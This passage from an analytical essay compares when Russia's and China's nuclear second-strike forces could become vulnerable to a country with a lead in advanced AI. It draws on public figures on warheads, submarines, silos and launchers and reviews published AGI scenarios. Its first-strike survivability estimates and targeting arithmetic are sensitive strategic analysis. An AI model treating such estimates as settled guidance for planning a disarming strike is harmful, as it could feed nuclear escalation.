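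Pimpale asks whether an attacker could destroy Russia's weapons, while the forum post mostly predicts that Russia's economy would become obsolete beside American and Chinese automated factories, until the country was vulnerable to political collapse like the Soviet Union. That might well be a disaster for Russia, but we can't use it to date the erosion of its deterrent. The Soviet state collapsed in 1991 without anyone disarming it, and Russia kept its deterrent through the poor years that followed.

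Pimpale recounts a better test from 2006, when Russia's forces were still recovering. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that a surprise American attack could destroy them. Their plan needed 2,890 warheads for 799 aim points. No attack came, and Russia has since replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles without the help of advanced AI. Pimpale thinks the plan would still largely work, with bombers probably left out of the first wave. But the United States now deploys only about 1,770 warheads, so it would need either the greater accuracy he expects or a shorter list of targets.

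### China's AI and factories

China's AI developers are strong. The best openly released models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by months. It is less clear how much of this strength China could keep if the United States cut it off.

China's position is weaker than it looks if its developers depend heavily on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Pimpale notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of trying to copy its Claude models this way. He thinks this is very hard to stop, because requests to a model can come from many places at once. But Chinese developers could not distill an attacker's best military models if the attacker kept them secret.

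The other doubt about China is its chip supply. SMIC, its main chipmaker, still depends on older machines from the Dutch company ASML, and export controls stop ASML from selling it the most advanced ones. Pimpale expects both China and the United States to have complete domestic supply chains by 2030. Until then, China could also slow American AI by trying to take Taiwan, which supplies most of the American AI industry's chips. Pimpale thinks such an attempt would probably deprive the United States of new chips for several years. Russia has no comparable way to slow American AI.

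The evidence on factories and construction is firmer. Kristensen and colleagues cite a CNN investigation that found missile plants and other sites linked to the Rocket Force had expanded by 21 million square feet, or about two square kilometres, since early 2020. By the Pentagon's count, China went from 18 DF-26 launchers in 2018 to 300 in 2025, an increase of about 40 a year. China finished two underground complexes at the Hami silo field in 2022 and 2023, while the field itself was still under construction.

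Russia's closest equivalent to the DF-26 is the Yars. The commander of Russia's missile forces counted about 150 of them in December 2020, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 207 in March 2026, an increase of roughly 11 a year. The DF-26 is smaller and has a much shorter range, so this comparison favors China, but the difference is still large.

China is slower when the technology is hard. It was due to start building the Type 096 submarine in the early 2020s, but in 2024 the Pentagon still expected construction to begin "soon". Missiles may also be a bottleneck, since China's ICBM launchers rose from 500 to 550 between the Pentagon's last two reports while its stock of missiles stayed at 400. If China felt threatened, it could probably dig tunnels and build launcher vehicles quickly, but it could not count on having a quiet submarine in time.

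### Russia's late programmes

Russia says it has replaced about 90 per cent of its Soviet-era ICBMs. It has given the same figure since 2023, and Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the war in Ukraine has taken priority. The table uses their dates, except for the Sarmat's new deadline.

| Programme | Plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat ICBM | In service in 2018 | First regiment promised by the end of the year |
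| Borei submarine *Dmitry Donskoy* | In service by the end of 2025 | Late |
| Last two planned Boreis | Construction to start in 2024 | Delayed further |
| Tu-160M bomber | Four in 2025, ten by 2027 | Two delivered by early January |
| PAK DA stealth bomber | State flight tests in February 2026 | First prototype for ground tests still in assembly in March |
| Yars silos at Kozelsk | Declared finished in December 2025 | Work not yet begun on two silos in March |

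The Sarmat has missed the most deadlines. Putin promised it for the end of 2022, and officials declared it ready in September 2023 (Hancock, *Sarmat Missile Held Back By Repeated Delays Despite Kremlin Boasts*, 2026). After the successful test in May 2026, the commander of the missile forces told Putin that the first regiment would be in place at Uzhur, in Siberia, by the end of the year (The Moscow Times, *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026*, 2026).

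Russia's latest promise to put the Sarmat into service may be close to the truth. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, describes the International Institute for Strategic Studies' analysis of images from June. The images show a loading vehicle beside a silo at Uzhur with its platform raised and empty, which suggests that crews had just lowered part of a missile into the silo. But the Sarmat has had only two known successful flights, and Russia has previously waited for three before putting an ICBM into service. An early version of the missile it replaces had 36 successful flights, according to a 2023 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment.

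AI could fix some causes of the delay but not others. The Carnegie commentary attributed the delay to the debts of the state space corporation and its contractors, made worse by the loss of Western technology. In July 2026 The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported on internal documents obtained by Dallas Analytics, a Ukrainian intelligence company, that point to other causes. In October 2022 the missile's designers had a factory ship parts to Uzhur before the defence ministry had agreed the technical specifications, so for almost a year the missile officially did not exist. A second missile could not leave the factory because it lacked the same paperwork. Russia also had too few of the special railway wagons needed to move the system, and many components have a single supplier, so one late payment can halt assembly.

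Dallas found no sign that sanctions had caused the failure. The company has an interest in embarrassing Russia, but its account is detailed and fits the record of missed deadlines. Better design software would not have helped much with any of these problems.

But most of these delays would hardly affect a second strike. Ten-warhead Sarmats in all 46 planned silos would carry 460 warheads, of which only about five would survive if 1 per cent of the silos did. Bombers parked on airfields would be no more likely to survive. The mobile missile divisions, which matter more, already have their new missiles, though stalled construction at garrisons leaves some vehicles in the open.

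The Borei delays are more serious. Each boat takes about eight years from keel-laying to delivery, longer than Pimpale's two to five years, so a submarine that Russia began after noticing the threat would arrive too late. The Boreis are meant to replace Russia's five remaining Delta IVs, which were built between 1985 and 1992. Russia retired another Delta IV in 2022 after 36 years. If it retired the rest at the same age, they would all be gone by about 2028, and the fleet would shrink from 13 boats to ten at most. Russia is more likely to keep them in service longer.

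### Russian AI, domestic and borrowed

Pimpale overstates the case in writing that Russia has no domestic AI expertise and cannot manufacture chips. The bank Sber and the internet company Yandex both train their own language models, and Mikron, a company near Moscow, makes chips, though with technology about 20 years old. Such chips can guide a missile but are useless for training a leading AI model. "Approximately zero" is close to right as a judgement of Russia's ability to compete at the frontier, but neither text supports it with figures on Russian computing power.

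Russia can still use AI without competing at the frontier. It can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines, where no foreign company could switch them off. But Chinese developers might stop releasing new ones, and a downloaded model could have hidden flaws that a foreign government knew about.

The shortage of chips would probably hurt Russia more than China. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, but redesigning weapons with thousands of AI agents at once would take a great many, and Russia would have to buy or smuggle them. China could supply them, and would have good reason to, because the United States has to hold back warheads to deter Russia and could use them against China if Russia were disarmed. Russia could also trade submarine technology for the chips. But Russia's deterrent would then depend on Chinese goodwill, and Beijing might prefer to keep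 Russia dependent.

### What a government can simply order

A defender can do a good deal without advanced AI. The forum post notes that camouflage and decoy vehicles are cheap, and nets over launchers are cheaper still. Pimpale accepts that even a country without much AI could mass-produce warheads and missiles, because the technology is old and well understood. He expects this to work for a while, but he argues that the attacker's costs keep falling while the defender's do not, so the defender could eventually pay more for each new silo than the attacker pays to defeat it.

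Putting more forces in the field is faster than building anything. In the earlier example, Russia had two submarines at sea on an ordinary day, and on average 64 of their warheads survived. Sending two more to sea would add another 64 surviving warheads, more than the number of Chinese warheads that survived on raised alert. Raising the share of mobile launchers on patrol from a fifth to two-fifths would add about 17. Russia could do both within weeks, though keeping it up for years would wear out crews and vehicles.

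In the model at the start of this section, each doubling of the number of survivors gains a country two years. These two measures would raise Russia's peacetime survivors from 90 to about 170, gaining it a little under two years. Moving permanently from day-to-day to raised alert would take China from three survivors to 50 and gain it about eight years, compared with between four and five years for Russia. China's leaders could therefore largely remove the weakness of low readiness by giving an order, if they were willing to accept a greater risk of accidents and unauthorised launches.

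That gain comes only once, and with both countries on raised alert, Russia is still ahead by a factor of nine. China can catch up only by building. In the model, its surviving forces would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year to last as long as Russia's would if Russia built nothing. So the forum post's ranking seems right for a race lasting a decade or more but wrong for a short one. If an attacker broke out in two to five years, new factories and submarines would come too late, and Russia's larger force would matter more than China's AI. But China can also build before such a breakout begins, and it is already doing so.

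### Purges in the Rocket Force

The case for China is weakest on the Rocket Force, which would have to carry out the repairs. In July 2023 an anti-corruption investigation removed its commander, its political commissar and several other senior officers. Kristensen and colleagues report that the new commander and commissar came from the navy and the air force, so neither had made his career in the missile forces. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, who would have approved purchases of nuclear weapons, lost his post that October.

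Corruption can make a force look stronger than it is, and a government won't repair faults it doesn't know about. The lids on Chinese missile silos reportedly would not open properly, but that fault came to light. If the covers seen over the Yumen silos in 2024 were for repairs, China fixed a serious problem quickly once it knew about it.

China would gain most from ordering the Rocket Force to keep warheads on its missiles, and more tunnels would not make up for warheads still in storage. The purges may therefore do more harm by making Xi unwilling to give that order.

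Russia's procurement has similar problems. The Insider reports that a former department head in the defence ministry's procurement division, whose name appears in the Sarmat documents, was arrested in May 2024 on charges of abuse of office. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian weapons have performed much worse in Ukraine than experts expected, and that some of the same causes could affect the nuclear forces.

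### Poseidon, Burevestnik and the orbital glider

Both countries have also tested weapons meant to get around missile defences. These weapons lower the chance of interception in the formula for leakage, but they don't help if the attacker destroys them on the ground or in port.

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range and a warhead that may have a yield in megatons. Russia began underwater trials in December 2018 and tested it again in October 2025, but Kristensen and colleagues did not believe it was operational in March 2026. The submarine *Belgorod*, which joined the navy in 2022, can reportedly carry six. A second carrier, the *Khabarovsk*, was due for delivery in 2021 but was not launched until November 2025. Both submarines will be based in Kamchatka, where a surprise attack could destroy them at the pier.

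Pimpale does not consider Poseidon a major threat. It can reach only coastal targets, so the attacker could place active sonar near its large coastal cities and intercept Poseidon with torpedoes. He adds that an attacker able to find missile submarines could also find Poseidon. At its claimed speed of 100 knots, it would certainly be loud, and it would still need more than a day to cross the Pacific from Kamchatka. But most torpedoes are slower, so they would have to be waiting in its path. The attacker would need a working defence at every port it was unwilling to lose, in addition to its missile defence. Poseidon might therefore postpone Russia's erosion date a little, provided a submarine carrying it was at sea when the attack came.

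Burevestnik is a ground-launched cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which should let it fly for many hours and avoid defences. It has failed nearly a dozen tests, and an attempt to recover one from the sea killed seven people. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023. Two years later the chief of the General Staff told him that another missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The suspected base, north of Moscow, has nine launch pads beside a national warhead store, and by March 2026 workers had finished four of its nine garages. An attacker would hit the store anyway, so missiles kept there would be unlikely to survive a first strike.

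China's equivalent is a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a weapon partway or all the way around the Earth and brings it down on its target from an unexpected direction. The weapon in the July 2021 test was a hypersonic glider, which flew for more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. In 2024 the Pentagon said China was probably still developing the system. If China deployed it on launchers that could survive a first strike, an attacker would have to defend against missiles from every direction. This would help China most if the attacker was relying on interceptors to stop the last few dozen warheads.

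## How AGI scenarios treat the rival's nuclear force

Several widely read scenarios describe a country that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can, and uses it to overpower its rivals. The rivals' nuclear weapons are an obstacle, but most of these scenarios cover them in a paragraph or two. The rival is nearly always China, though the arsenal described could belong to any large nuclear power. The scenarios leave out distinctive features of China's force, such as its stored warheads and the trouble its submarines have reaching deep water within range of their targets.

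### A race with China

In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In a passage on nuclear deterrents, he expects better sensors to find mobile launchers and "even the quietest current nuclear submarines", tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside the enemy's country, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He names no country in this passage and does not mention silos or early warning.

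Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army and lost only 31 tanks. But 31 nuclear warheads getting through would be a catastrophe for an attacker. American pilots in that war also had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped "99%". At that rate, a Chinese retaliation with 50 warheads would have about a 40% chance of landing at least one, and a Russian retaliation with 450 would land four or five on average.

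The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes a race between a fictional American company and its Chinese competitor. In August 2027, American officials begin to ask whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind to attack. In one of the two endings, the new weapons of 2028 include undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. None of the weapons listed is specifically for hunting mobile launchers. Russia hardly appears, though in the other ending it lags far behind in AI and hints at unspecified "strategic countermeasures".

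According to the scenario, a few thousand undersea drones might be enough. At the 10-kilometre spacing in Stefanick's example, about 4,400 could cover the Yellow Sea and the Bohai, but Russia's patrol areas would take 30,000. A few thousand might therefore be enough against Chinese submarines that had gone north to bring the United States within range of their missiles, but not against Russian submarines that had already dispersed.

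In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss a "transparent ocean", mobile launchers, missile defence and ways to confuse a defender. They don't describe any particular country's nuclear force in that passage, but the main rival elsewhere in the paper is China. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only if it comes before the rival's lead is large. A country whose nuclear deterrent would erode early would therefore have to decide sooner whether to attempt sabotage.

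More recent work also focuses on the United States and China. Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people access to destructive weapons. The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the two countries could agree to slow AI development. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain, it is a proposal rather than a prediction, so it does not forecast when any country's deterrent would fail.

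The clearest exception is the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which judges China and Russia separately. Pimpale is a partial exception. He describes the history of each country's early-warning system and treats China as a possible attacker but Russia only as a target. But his estimate of how long an attacker would need is the same whichever of the two it attacks.

### The case that deterrence will hold

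Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for Foreign Affairs, think nuclear weapons will continue to limit what an AI leader can do to its rivals. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy argued that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on wealth or military strength than on which side cares more and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on matters Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still struggle to coerce it.

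These examples weaken the forum post's argument that Russia would lose its influence once its economy became obsolete. They suggest that a poor country can keep considerable bargaining power as long as its nuclear weapons can survive an attack, though they do not rule out an internal collapse like the Soviet Union's.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a secure second strike to survive, because an attacker has to defeat every part of a deterrent at once and the defender can often respond cheaply. But to keep it secure, governments might build more weapons, move launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, all of which would raise the risk of an accident or of war.

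They discuss submarines, mobile launchers, missile defence and command systems, mostly without ranking Russia and China. They mention Russia's Perimeter system and its Poseidon torpedo, and note that both countries can use underwater sensors to guard submarines close to home. But Winter-Levy treats the two alike when he says many academics see little value in destroying 90 per cent of "Russian or Chinese nukes" because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Ten per cent would be about 180 of Russia's deployed strategic warheads, but about three of the Chinese warheads that may be on missiles in peacetime.

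Three warheads could still destroy three cities, so the argument may hold for China too. But Winter-Levy also described a second school of thought, which favours damage limitation and sees a great difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. For that school, China could become a tempting target long before Russia did.

### What the published dates refer to

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. They use this only as an illustration and avoid predicting timelines. The example concerns American missile submarines, which are harder to find than Russian or Chinese ones.

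The table lists this and the other timings.

| Work | Timing | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A couple of years, possibly months | The lead in superintelligence that would give complete military dominance |
| AI Futures Project | August 2027 | American officials worry about deterrence |
| AI Futures Project | 2029 | Both sides have new interceptors and missiles that are harder to intercept |
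| Pimpale | Mid-2030s | AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper |
| Pimpale | 2032 to 2038 | The period in which his scenario takes place |
| Pimpale | Two to five years | The time from a sufficient AI lead to a workable first strike |
| Pruet and colleagues | 2030 and 2040 | An imagined speed-up in undersea sensing research, and its results |

None of these works gives separate dates for Russia and China. The CSIS simulation comes closest, because it models a strike on China in 2025 and in 2035, but it doesn't do the same for Russia.

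Pimpale's timeline is the most useful because he explains what an attacker would have to build. He estimates that a strike would become workable two to five years after the attacker gained a "sufficient" lead, but he does not say how large that lead must be, so it is unclear when the period would start. If the United States gained such a lead in 2032, a strike would become workable between 2034 and 2037 by his estimate.

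The software part of his forecast already looks too slow. He expected AI to complete several-day software tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Faster software progress does not bring the satellites and interceptors forward by the same number of years because, as Pimpale points out, better AI stops speeding up research once people cannot run the experiments fast enough.

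The dates in *AI 2027* are also uncertain. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project said that when it published the scenario, 2027 was its most likely year for AGI, but its median estimates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* itself says that the progress it describes during 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower.

Forecasts that missile submarines will stay secure have a similar weakness, because research could speed up. If it went ten times faster, Stefanick's 20 years of progress would take two. But Sanchez's doubts about new sensors rest mainly on physical limits, which faster research might not remove.

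### Which parts fail first

The available evidence supports a rough order, but not a calendar year for either country. The next table shows what the United States, as the attacker, would need to defeat each part of the two forces.

| Part of the force | What the attacker needs | Which country loses it first | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | A way to follow every boat from port or find it later | China, whose boats are probably louder and have worse waters | Fairly sure now, much less so once China has the Type 096 |
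| Silos | Two or three accurate warheads for each silo, landing before its missile leaves | Neither, as both are already vulnerable, though China's use up nearly three times as many warheads | Fairly sure |
| Launchers in garrison | Enough surprise to catch them there | China, which probably has no armed launchers on patrol | Fairly sure, though the estimate of Russian patrols dates from Soviet times |
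| Dispersed launchers | Almost continuous tracking, and a way to close tunnels | Probably China, which has fewer warheads on them | Unsure, because no public model covers Russia's |
| Bombers | A strike on a few airfields | Both at once in peacetime, though only Russia's can reach the United States | Fairly sure |
| Launch on warning | Warheads that land before leaders can act, or a way to confuse them | China, as long as it stores its warheads | Depends on whether the missiles in its new silos are armed |
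| The order to retaliate | A way to cut off the leaders and every reserve command post | Probably China, which has no publicly known counterpart to Perimeter | Unsure, because both systems are secret |
| Missiles in flight | Enough interceptors, and a way to recognise decoys | China, which would have fewer missiles left | Fairly sure of the order, very unsure that anyone can build such a defence |

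China is first or tied in every row, but the rows are not equally important, because the erosion date depends on the part of the force that lasts longest. That part is probably submarines for Russia and mobile launchers for China on raised alert. In the earlier example of raised alert, submarines carry more than three-quarters of Russia's surviving warheads but less than a third of China's. An attacker that became excellent at finding submarines but no better at finding launchers would therefore weaken Russia's deterrent much more than China's.

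Pimpale expects the same network of radar satellites to find both submarines and launchers, which would bring the dates when Russia's and China's forces become vulnerable closer together. But submarines on patrol are usually too slow and too deep to leave much of a trace on the surface, so the network would probably find launchers first, which would hurt China more than Russia.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

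Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. He says the attacker would mainly have to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the defender can launch, both of which are hard. Both are easier against China, which keeps most of its warheads in storage and may have only one noisy submarine at sea, or none.

Russia would probably have more submarines at sea, missiles ready to launch and perhaps some mobile launchers on patrol. In the earlier example, Russia keeps about 90 warheads on average and China keeps about three.

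China's deterrent would therefore fail first, and it may already be close to failing against an attack of this kind. The new silos are the greatest source of uncertainty. The public does not know whether the missiles in them are armed, though American intelligence may know. If they were armed and China had an even chance of launching them in time, dozens more warheads would escape destruction on average. China's deterrent would still be more vulnerable than Russia's, but a surprise attack on China would no longer look easy.

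### An attack after weeks of crisis

A few weeks of crisis would help both countries, but China would gain proportionally more because its crews could fit warheads to missiles and drive the launchers to their tunnels. In the earlier example, Russia goes from having 30 times as many surviving warheads as China to having nine times as many, though China's deterrent still fails first.

One breakthrough would not reverse the order. If the attacker found and sank every Russian and Chinese submarine, Russia would have about 96 warheads left in this example and China about 33. China would match Russia only if its tunnels also protected its mobile launchers much better than the example assumes, so that half survived instead of a sixth. This could happen if AI made it possible to track launchers through Russian forests but was of little use against Chinese tunnels, although the United States may already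 be able to close some tunnels with conventional weapons.

Whether the attacker faces forces on raised alert depends partly on how it prepares. Pimpale compares a secret build-up with a public one, in which the attacker shows that it could win and hopes its rival will give in without a war. A public build-up would give Russia and China reason to disperse their forces, so the attacker would need to be able to win even against forces on raised alert, which is harder. A secret build-up might preserve surprise, but it could not frighten the rival into surrendering.

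### Very fast AI progress

Some researchers think AI could go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that countries become vulnerable for a time if AI progress gives a rival military advantages faster than they can adapt. His example was the Soviet Union, which for part of the Cold War was slow to quieten its submarines and change how it used them, though he said the American advantage in tracking them never made a disarming strike possible. Pimpale writes that the United States briefly had the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that many Americans in the 1980s believed they were close to having it again.

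Winter-Levy also pointed out that a sudden improvement in intelligence-analysis software could be almost invisible to rivals, because it would work on data that the United States already collects. China would probably suffer more from this than Russia. Its submarines are probably louder, so existing microphones should pick up more sound from them, and if its government didn't notice the improvement, it would have no reason to take its warheads out of storage. Better software could also help existing interceptors recognise decoys, which would hurt China more than Russia.

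China's AI industry might not help it in time. In *AI 2027*, Chinese developers are only two months behind in August 2027, but their AI speeds up research tenfold while the American AI speeds it up 25-fold. Being slightly behind gives China little protection if the American lead grows that fast. The forum post's prediction that China would do better than Russia depends on China having years to respond, and in this scenario it would have months at most.

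An attacker that also needed new hardware would have to move more slowly. Even in *AI 2027*, at least 16 months pass between the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027 and the new interceptors of 2029. Rivals would probably see such a build-up and could put their forces on higher alert, which would help China most. If the attacker eventually had thousands of interceptors for every missile, as Aschenbrenner imagines, Russia's extra warheads would make little difference, and both deterrents might fail at nearly the same time.

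Winter-Levy expects political and institutional limits to slow the attacker even if the technical ones disappear. Its government would have to test the new systems, decide to trust them and change its military plans. He also mentions an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that some of the problems may be too computationally hard for even extremely advanced AI to solve, though he is not sure he would go that far. Lalwani thinks governments should prepare for very fast progress even if they consider it unlikely.

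### What a single date hides

China's deterrent could fail before Russia's, even if a forecast gives a single year by which the United States could disarm "its rivals". The United States could then destroy China's forces but would still face Russia's, with fewer warheads left to deter an attack. Russia would also raise its alert as soon as the strike on China began, if not before. The United States could therefore surprise both countries only by striking them at the same time.

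In peacetime, the United States has enough deployed warheads to hit both countries' silos and garrisons. But it would also have to find Russia's submarines and any launchers on patrol, so it could not disarm both countries any sooner than it could disarm Russia. A president who attacked only China would be betting that Russia would stay out of the war.

Using a single date also assumes that the United States is the attacker. Pimpale considers a Chinese lead possible. In that case, forecasters would also need to estimate separate dates for a Chinese attack on the United States and a Chinese attack on Russia.

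China could not attack the United States this way with its present arsenal. The United States has 400 missiles in silos, and aiming two warheads at each would take 800, more than China's whole stockpile. China would also have to find the American submarines at sea, and Pimpale notes that NATO's mutual defence commitment could bring in nuclear-armed Britain and France. If China led in AI, it would first have to build many more weapons, though its factories would make that easier.

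Russia would be a more practical target for China in some ways. Attacking its silos and garrisons would take about 300 warheads, roughly half of China's stockpile. Chinese missiles would arrive much sooner than American ones, so Russia would have less warning. China could also use its DF-26s, which can reach much of Siberia. But China's attack submarines would have to travel to the Arctic to hunt Russia's northern submarines, and the United States would still have its arsenal.

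Governments may also differ in how many warheads they would risk facing. Pimpale and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* both suggest that an authoritarian government might accept more damage than a democratic one. Neither offers evidence, but if they are right, a Chinese leader might attack when an American president would still hold back.
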